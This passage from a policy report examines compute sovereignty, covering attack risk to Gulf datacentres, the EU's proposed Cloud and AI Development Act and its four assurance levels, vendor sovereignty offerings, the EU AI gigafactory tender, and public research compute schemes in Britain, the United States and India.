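Even a small risk of destruction can outweigh the saving from cheap energy. If a $30 billion cluster had a 1% chance each year of total loss, the expected loss would be $300 million a year. A constant one-gigawatt load uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, which would cost $438 million at an assumed 5 cents each. Halving that price would save only $219 million. Most attacks would destroy much less than the whole cluster, so the real expected loss could be far lower. But the comparison suggests that getting power sooner is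 a better reason to build in the Gulf than getting it cheaply.

The risk of attack is a reason both for and against choosing a foreign operator. An American operator may attract attacks from America's enemies, while Khazna, a domestic operator, says its datacentres kept running throughout the fighting, though it may have been lucky. But an American operator is better able to recover. Jesse Marks, who runs a consultancy, told EnterpriseAM that a hyperscaler can move its customers' work to datacentres in other countries fairly easily, whereas a state that runs its own has no obvious place to move it.

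A state can prepare for this by keeping a "digital embassy", a backup abroad that remains under the state's own law. Since 2019 Estonia has kept copies of its core government databases in a Luxembourg datacentre that Luxembourg's officials cannot enter without Estonian approval. No Gulf state has one yet. Marks thinks the main obstacle is finding a host that will accept sensitive work it isn't allowed to see. A digital embassy would protect a government's records much better than its AI capacity, because a copy of a database needs only a few servers, while a spare training cluster would cost billions of dollars.

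## Europe's cloud rules and the market for sovereign services

The UAE accepted American operators to get American chips. The European Union already relies on both and wants its public bodies to rely on them less. On 3 June 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), which would limit which cloud providers those bodies can use. According to the proposal, three non-EU hyperscalers hold over 70% of the European cloud market. EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered.

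The Act still needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Parliament's two lead negotiators presented their draft changes in November. On 1 December the Council's telecoms ministers took note of a progress report, according to the Slovak news agency TASR's *Ministerstvo*. The law firm Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) gives April 2027 as the provisional date for a full Parliament vote, and the EU hopes to adopt the law in late 2027. Most of it would apply a year later, and public bodies that had to change provider could take up to 12 more months. Some government systems might stay with their current providers until about the end of 2029.

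### The four levels

The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) define four "Union assurance levels". Providers at every level must be established in the EU, but those at the first two levels can be subsidiaries of foreign companies.

| Level | Ownership | Location | Operation | Expected share of public-sector use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Foreign control allowed | Infrastructure and customer data in the EU | Some support may come from outside the EU, with safeguards | 70% |
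| 2 | Foreign control allowed, if the provider can prevent its use to read data or disrupt the service | Staff in the EU as well | Support only from inside the EU | 20% |
| 3 | No foreign control, unless the Commission has approved the country | Same as level 2 | Staff must be EU citizens | 9% |
| 4 | No foreign control | Same as level 2, and sensitive data may never leave | Staff must be EU citizens, and no foreign company may control the software's development | 1% |

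The first three shares are the Commission's expectations for government data, as reported in *Cloud* by Germany's Digital Magazin. The last is the Commission's estimate for public services, as reported in Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers*.

National governments would decide which level each public activity needs, and review the decision every two years. They would consider how sensitive the data are and how much harm foreign access or a service interruption could do. Level 1 would be the minimum for all public bodies. Levels 2 to 4 would cover activities that help preserve "public order", in sectors such as energy, health, transport and banking, and in defence, policing, justice and border control. A public body could use an unrecognised provider if no recognised one could meet its needs, if a similar tender had recently failed,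 or if complying would cost disproportionately more. Techzine's *EU cloud plans in CADA are ambitious, but spare the US* predicts that the cost exception will keep some organisations on American clouds.

The Act would not stop a European AI developer from training its models on Amazon's machines, because the purchasing rules bind only public bodies. The Commission could later require private companies in critical sectors to assess their dependence. The Act also aims to triple the EU's datacentre capacity within five to seven years, partly through faster permits. Digital Magazin notes that the Act doesn't restrict who may build the new sites. Europe could end up with more American-owned compute as a result.

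Providers would assess themselves for level 1 and pay for an annual independent audit for the higher levels. They would apply to the authorities of the country where they have their main establishment, and other countries would have 60 days to object. Parliament's negotiators fear that this allows "label shopping", in which a provider seeks a lenient authority, and they want common standards and accredited auditors. European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026) reports that some stakeholders, mostly from outside the EU, consider the proposal discriminatory.

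American companies could reach level 3 only if the Commission approved the United States as a trusted country. To qualify, a country must have no measures that can compel a provider to disrupt its service or enforce foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not accept. It must also have none that impede the supply of state-of-the-art technology. The United States uses both sanctions and export controls, so it appears ineligible. But the Commission would decide, and it could come under pressure to interpret the conditions generously.

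The criteria do not cover hardware, so of the three levels of compute sovereignty, the Act addresses territory and the provider's nationality but not the chip vendor's. Read literally, the annex allows a level 4 service to run on Nvidia accelerators but may rule out the drivers and programming tools they need, because Nvidia largely controls these and level 4 excludes software whose development a foreign company controls. Levels 2 and 3 are more practical because they allow foreign software if the provider blocks remote features that could disrupt the service, has the source code of security-related parts audited, and has a plan to migrate if the vendor fails or a foreign government restricts it.

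### Orders to disclose and orders to stop

One of the two fears behind the Act is that the US government will obtain European data. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 requires American providers to hand over data they control in response to a valid legal order, even if the data are stored abroad. According to Digital Magazin, a University of Cologne legal opinion for Germany's interior ministry concluded that this includes data in EU datacentres. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) relays a report in The Register that Microsoft's lawyers acknowledged at a hearing in France that they could not rule out such an order. Their acknowledgement is evidence of a legal risk, but not of an actual disclosure.

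The other fear is that Washington will order a provider to stop its service. The CLOUD Act gives it no power to do this, but sanctions and export controls might. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the proposal, has warned of a foreign "kill switch" over essential services. Some smaller interruptions have already happened:

- Tech Times reports that Microsoft cancelled the email account of the International Criminal Court's chief prosecutor after the Trump administration sanctioned him. Microsoft has denied suspending its services to the court itself.
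- Nine days after the Commission published its proposal, a leading American AI model was suddenly unavailable, according to Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response To US AI Bans*. This appears to be Anthropic's temporary suspension of its newest models under American export controls.
- US export controls on Nvidia chips delayed Kazakhstan's first supercomputer.

These cases show that the US government can interrupt access to an account, a model or a supply of chips, and each needs a different defence. Customers who keep their own encryption keys can make stored data unreadable to the provider, which helps against a disclosure order but doesn't keep a service running. An order to shut down a European government's cloud remains hypothetical, and would be a far more hostile act than sanctioning one official.

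### What the vendors sell

American companies have responded to these fears with their own products. *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* (Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues, 2026), written for Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), surveys the main offers from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, AWS and OpenAI.

| Offer | What the customer gets | What the vendor keeps |
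|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's "AI factories" | A complete local cluster, often run by a national telecoms company | Chip design, key software and the supply of new chips |
| Microsoft's and Google's sovereignty controls | Limits on where data go and, from Microsoft, the option to hold the encryption keys | Ownership and operation |
| Microsoft's and Google's partner-operated clouds | A local company that runs the service and manages administrators' access | The underlying technology |
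| AWS European Sovereign Cloud | A separate cloud run by EU residents | Ownership, through German subsidiaries |
| Disconnected clouds from all three cloud companies | Machines in a secure local facility, managed by cleared local staff | The underlying technology |
| OpenAI for Countries | Models adapted to local needs and, in some countries, a local datacentre to run them | The models, which customers can't inspect or modify |

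Meinhardt and colleagues conclude that these offers often "reconfigure, rather than eliminate" dependence. A government that buys an AI factory no longer needs Amazon to run its machines, but it needs Nvidia, and switching to another chip vendor would mean rewriting a lot of software. Microsoft and AWS have promised to contest in court any order to suspend their European services, which suggests that their sovereignty controls don't put them beyond the reach of US law.

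Under the Act, the AWS cloud could reach level 2 if it passed the audit, but not level 3, because AWS owns it. Two partner-operated clouds in France might reach level 3. The defence company Thales is the majority owner of S3NS, which uses Google's technology, and two French companies jointly own Bleu, which uses Microsoft's. Besides ownership, auditors would have to consider whether a commercial relationship gives a foreign supplier influence over strategic decisions. Neither cloud looks able to reach level 4 while Google and Microsoft control the software's development.

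The survey relied on public information, much of it from the vendors, and did not test what happens when a vendor withdraws. HAI has received money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the brief's authors consults for Google. The finding about dependence is more credible because it is unwelcome to those funders. The advice that governments should accept some dependence on American companies suits them better, though it may still be right.

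### A cluster without its vendor

Suppose a European state owns 10,000 Nvidia accelerators, each about as fast as an H100, and a national telecoms company runs them. The accelerators already have several open-weight models installed, which anyone can download and run. The US government then bars Nvidia from providing software updates, spare parts or new accelerators. Assume 6% of the original accelerators fail each year and the state has 300 spares.

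| Function | After a month | After a year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the installed models | Unaffected | About 9,700 chips working | About 8,600 chips working |
| Training models | Unaffected | Works with the existing software | Slower, and newer methods may not run |
| Security | Little change | Unpatched flaws build up | Safest if disconnected from the internet |
| Repairs | From spares | Spare chips used up | Parts taken from broken servers |
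| Expansion | Orders delayed | None from Nvidia | None, unless another vendor can supply |

The number of working chips depends heavily on the failure rate. At a failure rate of 15% a year, only about 6,400 would still work after three years. Failures in other equipment could matter more, since one broken network switch might disconnect many working accelerators, so the state should keep spare switches and power supplies. It should also check that none of its software needs a licence that the vendor must renew, because the service could stop on the day such a licence expires.

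Otherwise, the cluster would keep most of its original capacity. With 10,000 chips, a training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about nine and a half months. With 8,600 it takes about 11. But the state would fall far behind other countries. If the world's stock of AI compute went on tripling every year, as it did in 2025, it would be 27 times as large after three years, and the cluster's share of it would fall to

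0.86 / 27 = 3.2% of the original share.

Almost all of that fall comes from growth elsewhere rather than broken chips. A government that only needs to translate documents or search medical records might barely notice it, but one that wanted to train models near the frontier would have lost the chance to do so.

A state that rented the same machines from an American cloud company could lose access to them on the first day. If it used a partner-operated cloud instead, it would probably be in much the same position as the owner, with a service that still worked but no longer received updates.

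### Owning the cluster or securing access

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told an audience in Paris in 2023 that "every region and every country needs to build their sovereign AI". Nvidia profits from these projects, and Meinhardt and colleagues put its revenue from sovereign AI at roughly $30 billion, or 14% of the total, and cite a projection of $200 billion in the coming years. They found that Nvidia had led or supported AI factories in 25 countries. Sovereign AI customers also make Nvidia less dependent on the American hyperscalers, which are developing their own chips.

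The argument can be right even if a seller benefits from it. In the example, ownership protects the state well against an interruption that lasts months, though known interruptions have been short or limited. A domestic owner and operator with no American parent is also much harder to reach with a CLOUD Act order. Ownership also lets a government reserve computing time for local developers, some of whom had been "at the back of the line".

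The Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation founded by the former British prime minister, argues in *Sovereignty in the Age of AI* that states should secure access to AI and not try to own everything. The institute also has industry ties, since Oracle's Larry Ellison is a major donor. The three-year column supports its argument. The state still depended on Nvidia despite owning its cluster, which would have aged even if Washington had never intervened. Owning chips also would not give the state the best models, because OpenAI and other leading developers do not sell theirs outright.

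Access is weakest in the first month. A contract with an American provider is of little use if the US government orders that provider to stop, and a second American provider might receive the same order. A state that relies on access therefore needs a supplier outside US jurisdiction with enough spare capacity, which is hard to find when EU providers hold only about 15% of their home market. Access can also disappear for commercial reasons, as when OpenAI shelved its Stargate UK datacentre project this year.

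A state can combine the two approaches by owning enough compute for services that must not stop and renting the rest. The Commission expects about a tenth of public-sector use to need level 3 or 4. If the state in the example needed 10,000 chips for all its public services, it would own 1,000. At the $16,650 a year per GPU calculated for the Colossus 1 lease, those 1,000 would cost about $17 million a year, compared with $167 million for owning all 10,000. The Commission's shares refer to data and services rather than chips, so the right number of chips could be quite different. A hospital's records may need very little AI compute, while a defence ministry analysing satellite images could need a great deal.

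## Europe's AI gigafactories: public money and part ownership

AI gigafactories are large datacentres that the European Union wants private consortia to build and run, partly with public money. The EU plans up to seven, where European companies, researchers and public bodies could train and run very large AI models. The law behind the scheme lets the EU own part of the machines. But when the EU invited bids in July 2026, it chose to buy computing time instead, with some powers that customers don't usually have.

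### Size, cost and who may apply

The gigafactories would add to a network of 19 smaller "AI factories", publicly funded centres that give researchers and young companies access to AI chips and technical help. The most powerful of these uses JUPITER, a German supercomputer equivalent to about 24,000 H100s, according to *Tender Specifications* (2026) from EuroHPC JU, the body through which the EU and national governments fund supercomputers. Others are much smaller. Faye (2026) reports in *Sovereign AI factory in Germany wins startups with no lock-in* that HammerHAI in Stuttgart will run on about 700 kilowatts and was still waiting for its new hardware in November. A full-size gigafactory would need at least 120 megawatts, about 170 times as much.

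The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) provides the legal basis. It describes gigafactories as having at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the most powerful AI factories. The tender turns this into two sizes:

| | Medium project | Large project |
|---|---|---|
| Number of projects | Up to 4 | Up to 3 |
| Minimum in the first phase | 25,000 H100e | 40,000 H100e |
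| Minimum at full size | 75,000 H100e | 100,000 H100e |
| EU money in the first phase, per project | Up to €100 million | Up to €200 million |
| Further EU money in the second phase | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU's money, which brings the public total to as much as €10 billion. The Commission hopes for another €20 billion from private investors. Stan (2026) points out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* that the EU has committed only about €1 billion so far, which covers the first phase. The rest depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which starts in 2028.

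At their minimum full size, the seven gigafactories together would have 600,000 H100 equivalents, about a third of what OpenAI was using in December 2025. But one large gigafactory could finish a training run of 10^26 FLOP in about a month if it were used for nothing else.

Bidders can be consortia or companies set up for the purpose. A company based in the EU and under European control must lead each project, but companies from other countries can join, subject to security restrictions. A member state must also have promised money before the call opened. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* lists 18 states that have signed up to buy computing time.

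The regulation caps the EU's contribution at 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. For a large project, this may be a tighter limit than the €1 billion ceiling. EuroHPC JU expects a gigafactory to cost at least €4–5 billion. If computing equipment made up 80% of a €5 billion project, the EU could contribute no more than €680 million. The consortium pays whatever the EU and national governments don't, plus all the running costs.

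### Buying time instead of machines

Under the regulation's first option, EuroHPC JU would own a share of the computing equipment, but not of the company that runs it, for at least five years. If that share later passed to the consortium, the EU would receive its remaining value as computing time. The tender uses the second option, a guaranteed purchase of computing time worth up to the same 17%.

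The choice could greatly affect how much computing the public gets. Suppose a large project spends €1.18 billion on 40,000 H100e in its first phase, so that the EU's €200 million is 17% of the cost, and national governments pay the same. If they put the money into equipment, the regulation gives them time in proportion to their contribution. That would be 34% of the total, or 13,600 chips running constantly, and the consortium would pay for the power and staff. If they instead spend €400 million over five years at an assumed price of €2.50 per H100e-hour, they get

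€400 million / (€2.50 × 8,760 × 5) = about 3,650 chips,

or 9% of the total. The price would have to fall to about €0.67 an hour before the purchase bought as much time as the investment. The real price could be well below €2.50, because EuroHPC JU asks for large volume discounts and scores bids partly on price. But it is also buying managed services, which normally cost more than bare chips.

A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million chip-hours, which would take more than two years with the 9% share or seven months with the 34% share. These comparisons overstate what the purchase could do, since 40% of the time first bought from a large project would be for ready-made services such as hosted models. The consortium also need only provide a single large block of chips for a heavy training job "on a best-efforts basis".

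Buying computing time protects public money better if a project goes wrong. EuroHPC JU and the governments start paying only when the datacentre has passed a technical audit and is ready to operate, and they don't end up owning obsolete chips.

Some governments may still become part-owners through the consortia. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reports that the Spanish and Catalan governments belong to a consortium with Telefónica, Banco Santander and others. Italy's planned bid relies heavily on companies in which the state has a stake, including Poste Italiane, TIM and Eni, according to Key4biz's *Gigafactory AI, più che le città si candidano le partecipate di Stato*.

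### From announcement to tender

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | The Commission announces the plan |
| June 2025 | It receives 76 non-binding expressions of interest |
| January 2026 | The Council adopts the regulation; the Commission plans a call by the end of March |
| 30 July 2026 | EuroHPC JU opens the call, with a deadline of 12 November |
| October 2026 | The deadline moves to 3 December |
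| 5 November 2026 | The deadline for medium projects moves to 4 February 2027 |
| Late November 2026 | The deadline for large projects reportedly moves to 30 December |

*The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment paper (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), reported in June 2026 that no construction had begun. At the start of December, no consortium had won and bidding was still open. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) attributes October's extension to a lack of bids. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says the deadline was extended again in November because some member states needed more time to complete their budget procedures. The 30 December date comes from El Derecho.

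Several groups intend to bid. TelecomTV's *Telia, Nokia form AI gigafactory alliance* describes a Nordic and Baltic consortium that would spread its chips across sites in Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden. Deutsche Telekom is considering a bid but is still wary of the economics.

The Commission expects to choose winners in early 2027, and each must open within 18 months of signing its contract. A consortium that signed in June 2027 could open as late as December 2028, almost four years after the announcement, with only its first phase in place. Phillips-Robins and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which received its first chips in the same month that the Commission received the 76 expressions of interest. By December 2025 the site was running an estimated 100,000 GB200s. At 2.5 H100e each, they provide about 250,000 H100e, more than the minimum first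 phases of all seven gigafactories combined.

### What a year's delay costs

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model to find out what makes a country attractive for AI datacentres. It estimates the lifetime value of a hypothetical 100-megawatt site in each of ten countries. The inputs are the costs of equipment, construction, electricity, maintenance and staff; taxes; the time needed to start operating; and revenue over 12 years, followed by an estimate of what the business would then be worth. In the United States the site is worth roughly $10 billion, and the model gives these losses:

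| Change | Loss in lifetime value |
|---|---|
| One-year delay | $543 million |
| Electricity price doubles | $441 million |
| State tax incentives end | $338 million |
| 20% tariff on servers, of which buyers bear 60% | $172 million |
| Extra cooling in a hot climate | $60 million |

At full capacity the site would earn nearly $200 million a month. A delay postpones this revenue, which makes it worth less. Electricity matters relatively little because it costs under 5% of revenue in the model. Chips and other computing equipment account for most of the investment and cost about the same everywhere.

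The ranking largely follows construction times. The United Arab Emirates comes first, at about 22 months from project approval to first operation, and the United States second, at 24. Finland and Canada come next, followed by India, and Germany comes last, at 42 months. An extra year's delay would drop the United States to fifth. The baseline leaves out the effects of the war with Iran; a prolonged conflict would push the UAE down to sixth.

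The researchers call their conclusions tentative. They relied mainly on public data, had to make many contestable assumptions, and trust the trends more than any single figure. The order of the first two rows is especially uncertain. In the model, a 5% increase in revenue raises the site's value by about 8.5%. If a fall in revenue works the same way and the cost of delay shrinks in proportion to the site's value, an 11% fall would make the doubling of electricity prices more expensive than the delay. Chip rental prices have moved by more than that this year, rising about 30%.

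Speed would still matter a great deal to a gigafactory, because the tender's 18-month limit is shorter than the model's estimate for any of the ten countries. A consortium that starts from nothing in Germany probably couldn't meet the limit, but one with a site that already has permits and a grid connection might. The first phase needs only 15–50 megawatts, depending on the project.

A consortium that could start building now might also lose more by waiting for public money than the money is worth to it. The first phase of a medium project needs 15–30 megawatts. If losses are proportional to size, a year's wait would cost such a project about $80–160 million. EuroHPC JU and the governments would pay it around €200 million over five years, but only part of that would be profit.

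### Faster permits or public money

Phillips-Robins and colleagues advise governments not to spend scarce public money on energy subsidies, tax cuts or other support for a lucrative industry. They recommend quicker permits and grid connections instead. A government that can offer these can ask for clean energy or grid investment in return, for example, so it doesn't need a financial stake to impose conditions.

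This advice is persuasive for a company like Google, because the model assumes a hyperscaler that pays for the datacentre out of its own cash flow. Many European bidders would have to borrow, and a public customer committed for five years gives lenders some assurance of revenue. EuroHPC JU describes its role as that of an "anchor customer" that reduces the risk for private investors. But Deutsche Telekom's hesitation suggests that some bidders may decide the commitment is too small.

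The Commission also has aims that faster permits would not achieve, most clearly access for start-ups, because a private datacentre would have no reason to give computing time away. The regulation makes the EU's share of computing time free for public bodies, for innovation by small and growing companies, and for industrial research with certain EU funding. It also allows free use by European projects that develop open frontier models and are selected by competition.

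The case for security of supply is more mixed. The machines would stand in the EU and European staff would run the core systems, but the chips would be American. The Commission has signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm to help consortia obtain hardware. All three companies are subject to US export controls. EuroHPC JU encourages bidders to introduce European chips in the second phase and expects a European-controlled software system within four years of opening. Faye reports that even the head of the Stuttgart centre considers full independence, including European processors, unrealistic in the near term.

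A large joint order could strengthen Europe's bargaining position. The regulation lets EuroHPC JU negotiate framework contracts through which all the consortia could buy processors. But 600,000 H100e is about 3% of what vendors had sold worldwide by the end of 2025, so Nvidia would have little need to make large concessions. The Commission also hopes that predictable demand will encourage European chip design, according to ITPro's *Applications open for EU AI gigafactories*.

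### Conditions on allocation, safety and energy

A regulator can set rules for a datacentre but can't usually decide who gets to use it. An investor or large customer can negotiate for that power. The gigafactory scheme gives it to public bodies for the computing time they buy, which is about 9% of the total in the earlier example. Commercial customers would use most of the rest.

These customers could include American hyperscalers. EuroHPC JU lets large customers run their part of a gigafactory without meeting the scheme's sovereignty and data-location conditions. In a March letter, the German AI industry association KI Bundesverband (2026) had asked the EU to reject any consortium in which non-European hyperscalers held a dominant or controlling position. The requirement for a European-controlled leader partly meets this request, but the regulation doesn't limit how much capacity a hyperscaler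 may rent.

The EU does keep some control over the whole site. Each gigafactory must have a public governance body, made up of the Commission and the governments that fund it. The consortium needs this body's approval to:

- give access to a foreign organisation that might raise concerns about the EU's security or strategic interests
- make substantial changes to the gigafactory's ownership, control or finances that affect public interests
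- significantly change its strategic purpose.

These powers apply even though the EU is only buying computing time. Many governments can already block a foreign takeover, but far fewer can veto a datacentre's individual customers. The consortium must also screen end users throughout the site, including those who rent through a hyperscaler. The EU would thus secure by contract, for seven datacentres, customer checks similar to those the US Commerce Department proposed for cloud providers in 2024 but never finalised.

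The regulation requires much less on AI safety. The agreement with each consortium must cover 13 subjects, from ownership to arbitration, but these don't include testing models or reporting large training runs. The EU AI Act already places such duties on developers. A gigafactory contract could help enforce them by requiring the operator to give the Commission its records of large jobs.

The regulation makes sustainability and efficiency one of the criteria for choosing winners, and the tender calls for best practice in the use of power and water. But the tender's minimum energy requirements cover only how much power a site has, not where it comes from. As a buyer, the EU could insist that operators publish their hourly electricity and water use, reduce demand when the grid is short of power, or avoid gas turbines. A general law requiring the same of every datacentre would do more for the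 environment but take longer to pass.

A government that holds a stake in a gigafactory also has a reason to regulate it leniently. If Spain's bid wins, the Spanish government will be a member of the consortium, a funder and a customer, while Spanish authorities enforce the rules the site must follow. Strict enforcement could cost the government money. The public governance body offers little protection against this, because its members come from the Commission and the governments paying for the gigafactory.

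## Public compute for researchers: Britain, the United States and India

Most university groups and small companies need far less compute than a gigafactory would provide, but more than they can afford. Several governments now help them get it. Davies and Vipra (2025) call this "public compute" in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. Their term covers any scheme in which government money gives particular groups access to computing, whoever owns the chips.

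Britain pays for machines that universities run. The United States gives researchers time on existing federal machines and passes on donations from companies. India pays part of the bill when approved users rent chips from private suppliers.

| | Britain: AI Research Resource | United States: National AI Research Resource pilot | India: IndiaAI Mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | Two universities | Federal agencies, universities and companies | Private cloud companies |
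| Accelerators | 5,448 Nvidia GH200s and about 576 AMD MI355Xs | No fleet of its own | Just over 38,000 of several makes at the end of 2025 |
| Public cost | More than £350 million by 2030 for the first two machines | Mainly time on machines the agencies already had | ₹10,372 crore (about $1.2 billion) over five years for the whole mission |
| Price to the user | Free | Free | About ₹65 an hour on average (just over 70 US cents) |
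| Selection | Peer review, partly by lot | Review of proposals | Government review of applications |

### Britain's machines

The AI Research Resource (AIRR) consists of Isambard-AI in Bristol and Zenith in Cambridge, according to the UK government's *AI Research Resource*. The University of Bristol's *Inside the UK's most powerful AI supercomputer* lists 5,448 Nvidia GH200s in Isambard-AI. Each combines a general-purpose processor with a GPU about as fast as an H100, so the machine provides roughly 5,400 H100e.

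Zenith's size can be estimated from its core count. TOP500 (2026), a ranking of the world's fastest supercomputers, lists a Cambridge system with 156,672 cores that appears to be Zenith. According to the University of Cambridge's *Zenith Quick Start Guide*, each server has 128 processor cores and eight AMD GPUs. If each GPU counts as 256 cores, a server has 2,176 cores, and the full system has 72 servers and 576 GPUs. At about 2.5 H100e each, the GPUs bring the national total to about 6,900 H100e.

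Isambard-AI cost £225 million and supported around 1,000 projects and more than 4,000 users in its first year, according to the University of Bristol's *One year on, UK's most powerful AI supercomputer is driving breakthroughs*. Its chips can supply at most 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, so the average project received no more than about 48,000, equivalent to running five or six chips all year.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, shares out much of the time through routes of different sizes:

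| Route | GPU-hours per project | Total on offer |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway, for first-time users and testing | Up to 10,000 | No fixed total |
| Rapid Access, for small companies | Up to 20,000 | No fixed total |
| Innovator, closed January 2026 | 50,000–150,000 | 2 million |
| An earlier large call | 200,000–1 million | 8 million |
| AI open access, closed July 2026 | 50,000–1.4 million | 8 million |

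The UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK* gives the limits for the two small routes, and UKRI notices give those for the Innovator route and the earlier large call. Start-ups backed by the government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can get up to 1 million hours each through a separate route, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

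The UK government's *AI open access call* (2026) sets out the rules for the latest large call. Each applicant reviews up to five other proposals, and anyone who misses the review deadline loses their own application. The organisers keep reviewers in separate pools so that marking down a rival doesn't improve a reviewer's own chances. They then sort the proposals into three tiers. The top tier has priority, with a partly random draw if there isn't enough computing time for everyone in it, and the middle tier may enter a draw for what remains. Draws are reasonable here because reviewers can't rank good proposals precisely.

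Under British subsidy rules, companies that receive free compute must still fund part of the project themselves. The compute can make up at most 70% of a small company's costs on an industrial research project. A small company that received compute worth £300,000 would therefore need a project costing about £429,000 and have to fund the other £129,000 itself. For a medium-sized company developing a product, the limit is 35%.

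Bristol describes every call as oversubscribed, but that description doesn't show how many hours applicants asked for or how many good projects missed out. The latest large call offered 8 million hours, or 17% of Isambard-AI's yearly maximum, which is enough for five projects of the largest size or 160 of the smallest.

One of the larger projects, UK-LLM, is building language models from scratch for Welsh, Irish, Scottish Gaelic and Cornish. It has used more than half a million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Stories from a sovereign AI supercomputer*. At $3 an hour, about what Anthropic first paid SpaceX, that time would have cost over $1.5 million. Other users have trained software to detect illness in dairy cows, mapped air pollution in fine detail and looked for skin-tone bias in apps that detect skin cancer. The University of Cambridge reports that researchers in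 Cambridge retrained IceNet, a sea-ice forecasting system, on Zenith and improved its accuracy. The universities that run the machines chose these examples, so the examples are weak evidence of value for money, though they are good evidence of how people use the machines.

### The American broker

The National Science Foundation, a federal research funder, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. A federal task force had recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years on the full version. The pilot began instead with time on computers that federal agencies already funded, and with contributions from companies. Nvidia pledged $30 million of technology, including software, and Microsoft pledged $20 million of cloud credits.

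American researchers and teachers submit proposals, and successful applicants receive time on a suitable machine or credits from a company. The pilot has supported several hundred projects. It has no fleet to count in H100e because it borrows from many sources, but the two pledges indicate the scale of the donations. If Nvidia and Microsoft had given all $50 million as H100 time at $3 an hour, researchers would have received about 17 million hours, equivalent to about 1,900 chips running for a year, in addition to time on federal machines.

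Davies and Vipra classify both NAIRR and Britain's AIRR as direct provision for AI. The two schemes look alike to researchers, who pay nothing to use either. They differ in that Britain would still have its machines if the funding or goodwill stopped.

### India's subsidised hours

India's government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024. Under the mission, the government invited cloud companies to offer accelerators at agreed prices, and it pays up to 40% of the bill for approved start-ups, researchers and public bodies. By the end of 2025 the companies had offered just over 38,000 accelerators, including Nvidia, AMD and Intel chips and Google's TPUs, and in February 2026 the government promised another 20,000.

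The mission has made much larger compute grants than Britain. Sarvam AI, a start-up in Bengaluru, received six months' use of 4,096 H100s, about 18 million chip-hours, to build language models for India. That is nearly 13 times the maximum in Britain's latest call. In February 2026 Sarvam presented two models that it had trained from scratch. The larger has 105 billion parameters, the internal values that a model adjusts in training.

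Britain spreads its public computing time across a thousand projects, whereas India has given a few companies enough to build a national model. India's approach is more likely to produce a competitive model, but the outcome depends more on which companies officials choose.

### What the combined fleets could train

If India's chips average one H100e each, the British and Indian fleets together have about 45,000 H100e. Adding the estimate for American donations, but not federal machines, brings the total to about 47,000. That is less than 3% of the roughly 1.7 million H100e that OpenAI was using in December 2025. Britain's fleet is 0.4% of OpenAI's figure.

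These are the largest training runs that some of the allocations could complete at 40% of peak speed:

| Allocation | Training compute |
|---|---|
| Average Isambard-AI project (at most 48,000 hours) | 7 × 10^22 FLOP |
| Maximum in Britain's open access call (1.4 million hours) | 2 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Sarvam's grant (18 million hours) | 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP |
| All of Isambard-AI for a year | 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP |

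A common rule of thumb puts training at six operations per parameter for each token, or piece of a word, in the training data. By that rule, the maximum British grant could train a model with 30 billion parameters on about 11 trillion tokens:

2 × 10^24 / (6 × 3 × 10^10) ≈ 1.1 × 10^13 tokens.

That is a useful model, though well short of the frontier. Sarvam's grant was in principle large enough to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP, the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. None of the four allocations reaches 10^26 FLOP. A training run of that size would take almost 18 months on Isambard-AI, with no other users on the machine.

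Most academic research needs far less than that. A group can adapt an existing open-weight model, train small models to test a theory, or analyse medical scans. Safety researchers can study large models too, because each Isambard-AI server has about 864 gigabytes of shared memory, enough to hold a model with several hundred billion parameters at one byte each. But researchers can't repeat a leading developer's training run to check its claims, or test whether a safety method still works at full scale.

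The British government plans to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030. Twenty times Isambard-AI would be about 109,000 H100e, or 6% of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. A realistic aim for public compute is therefore to support work that frontier developers neglect rather than to keep up with them.

### Ageing and idle machines

An owner's machines lose value even when nobody is using them. Dawn, Zenith's predecessor in Cambridge, supported more than 350 projects but spent little more than a year in full national service. The technology minister Kanishka Narayan told Parliament (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026) that in July 2024 Dawn was running about 400 of its eventual 1,024 Intel chips for a limited group of early users. AIRR opened fully a year later. According to Cambridge University Hospitals, Zenith began early service in August 2026 and has replaced Dawn.

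Isambard-AI hasn't grown since it opened. Narayan gave the same number of chips for July 2025 and April 2026, and the leading developers were adding compute quickly over that period. Asked when the government had bought the chips, Narayan replied in June that his department held no central information on the dates for individual chips. A record of those dates would help an owner plan replacements.

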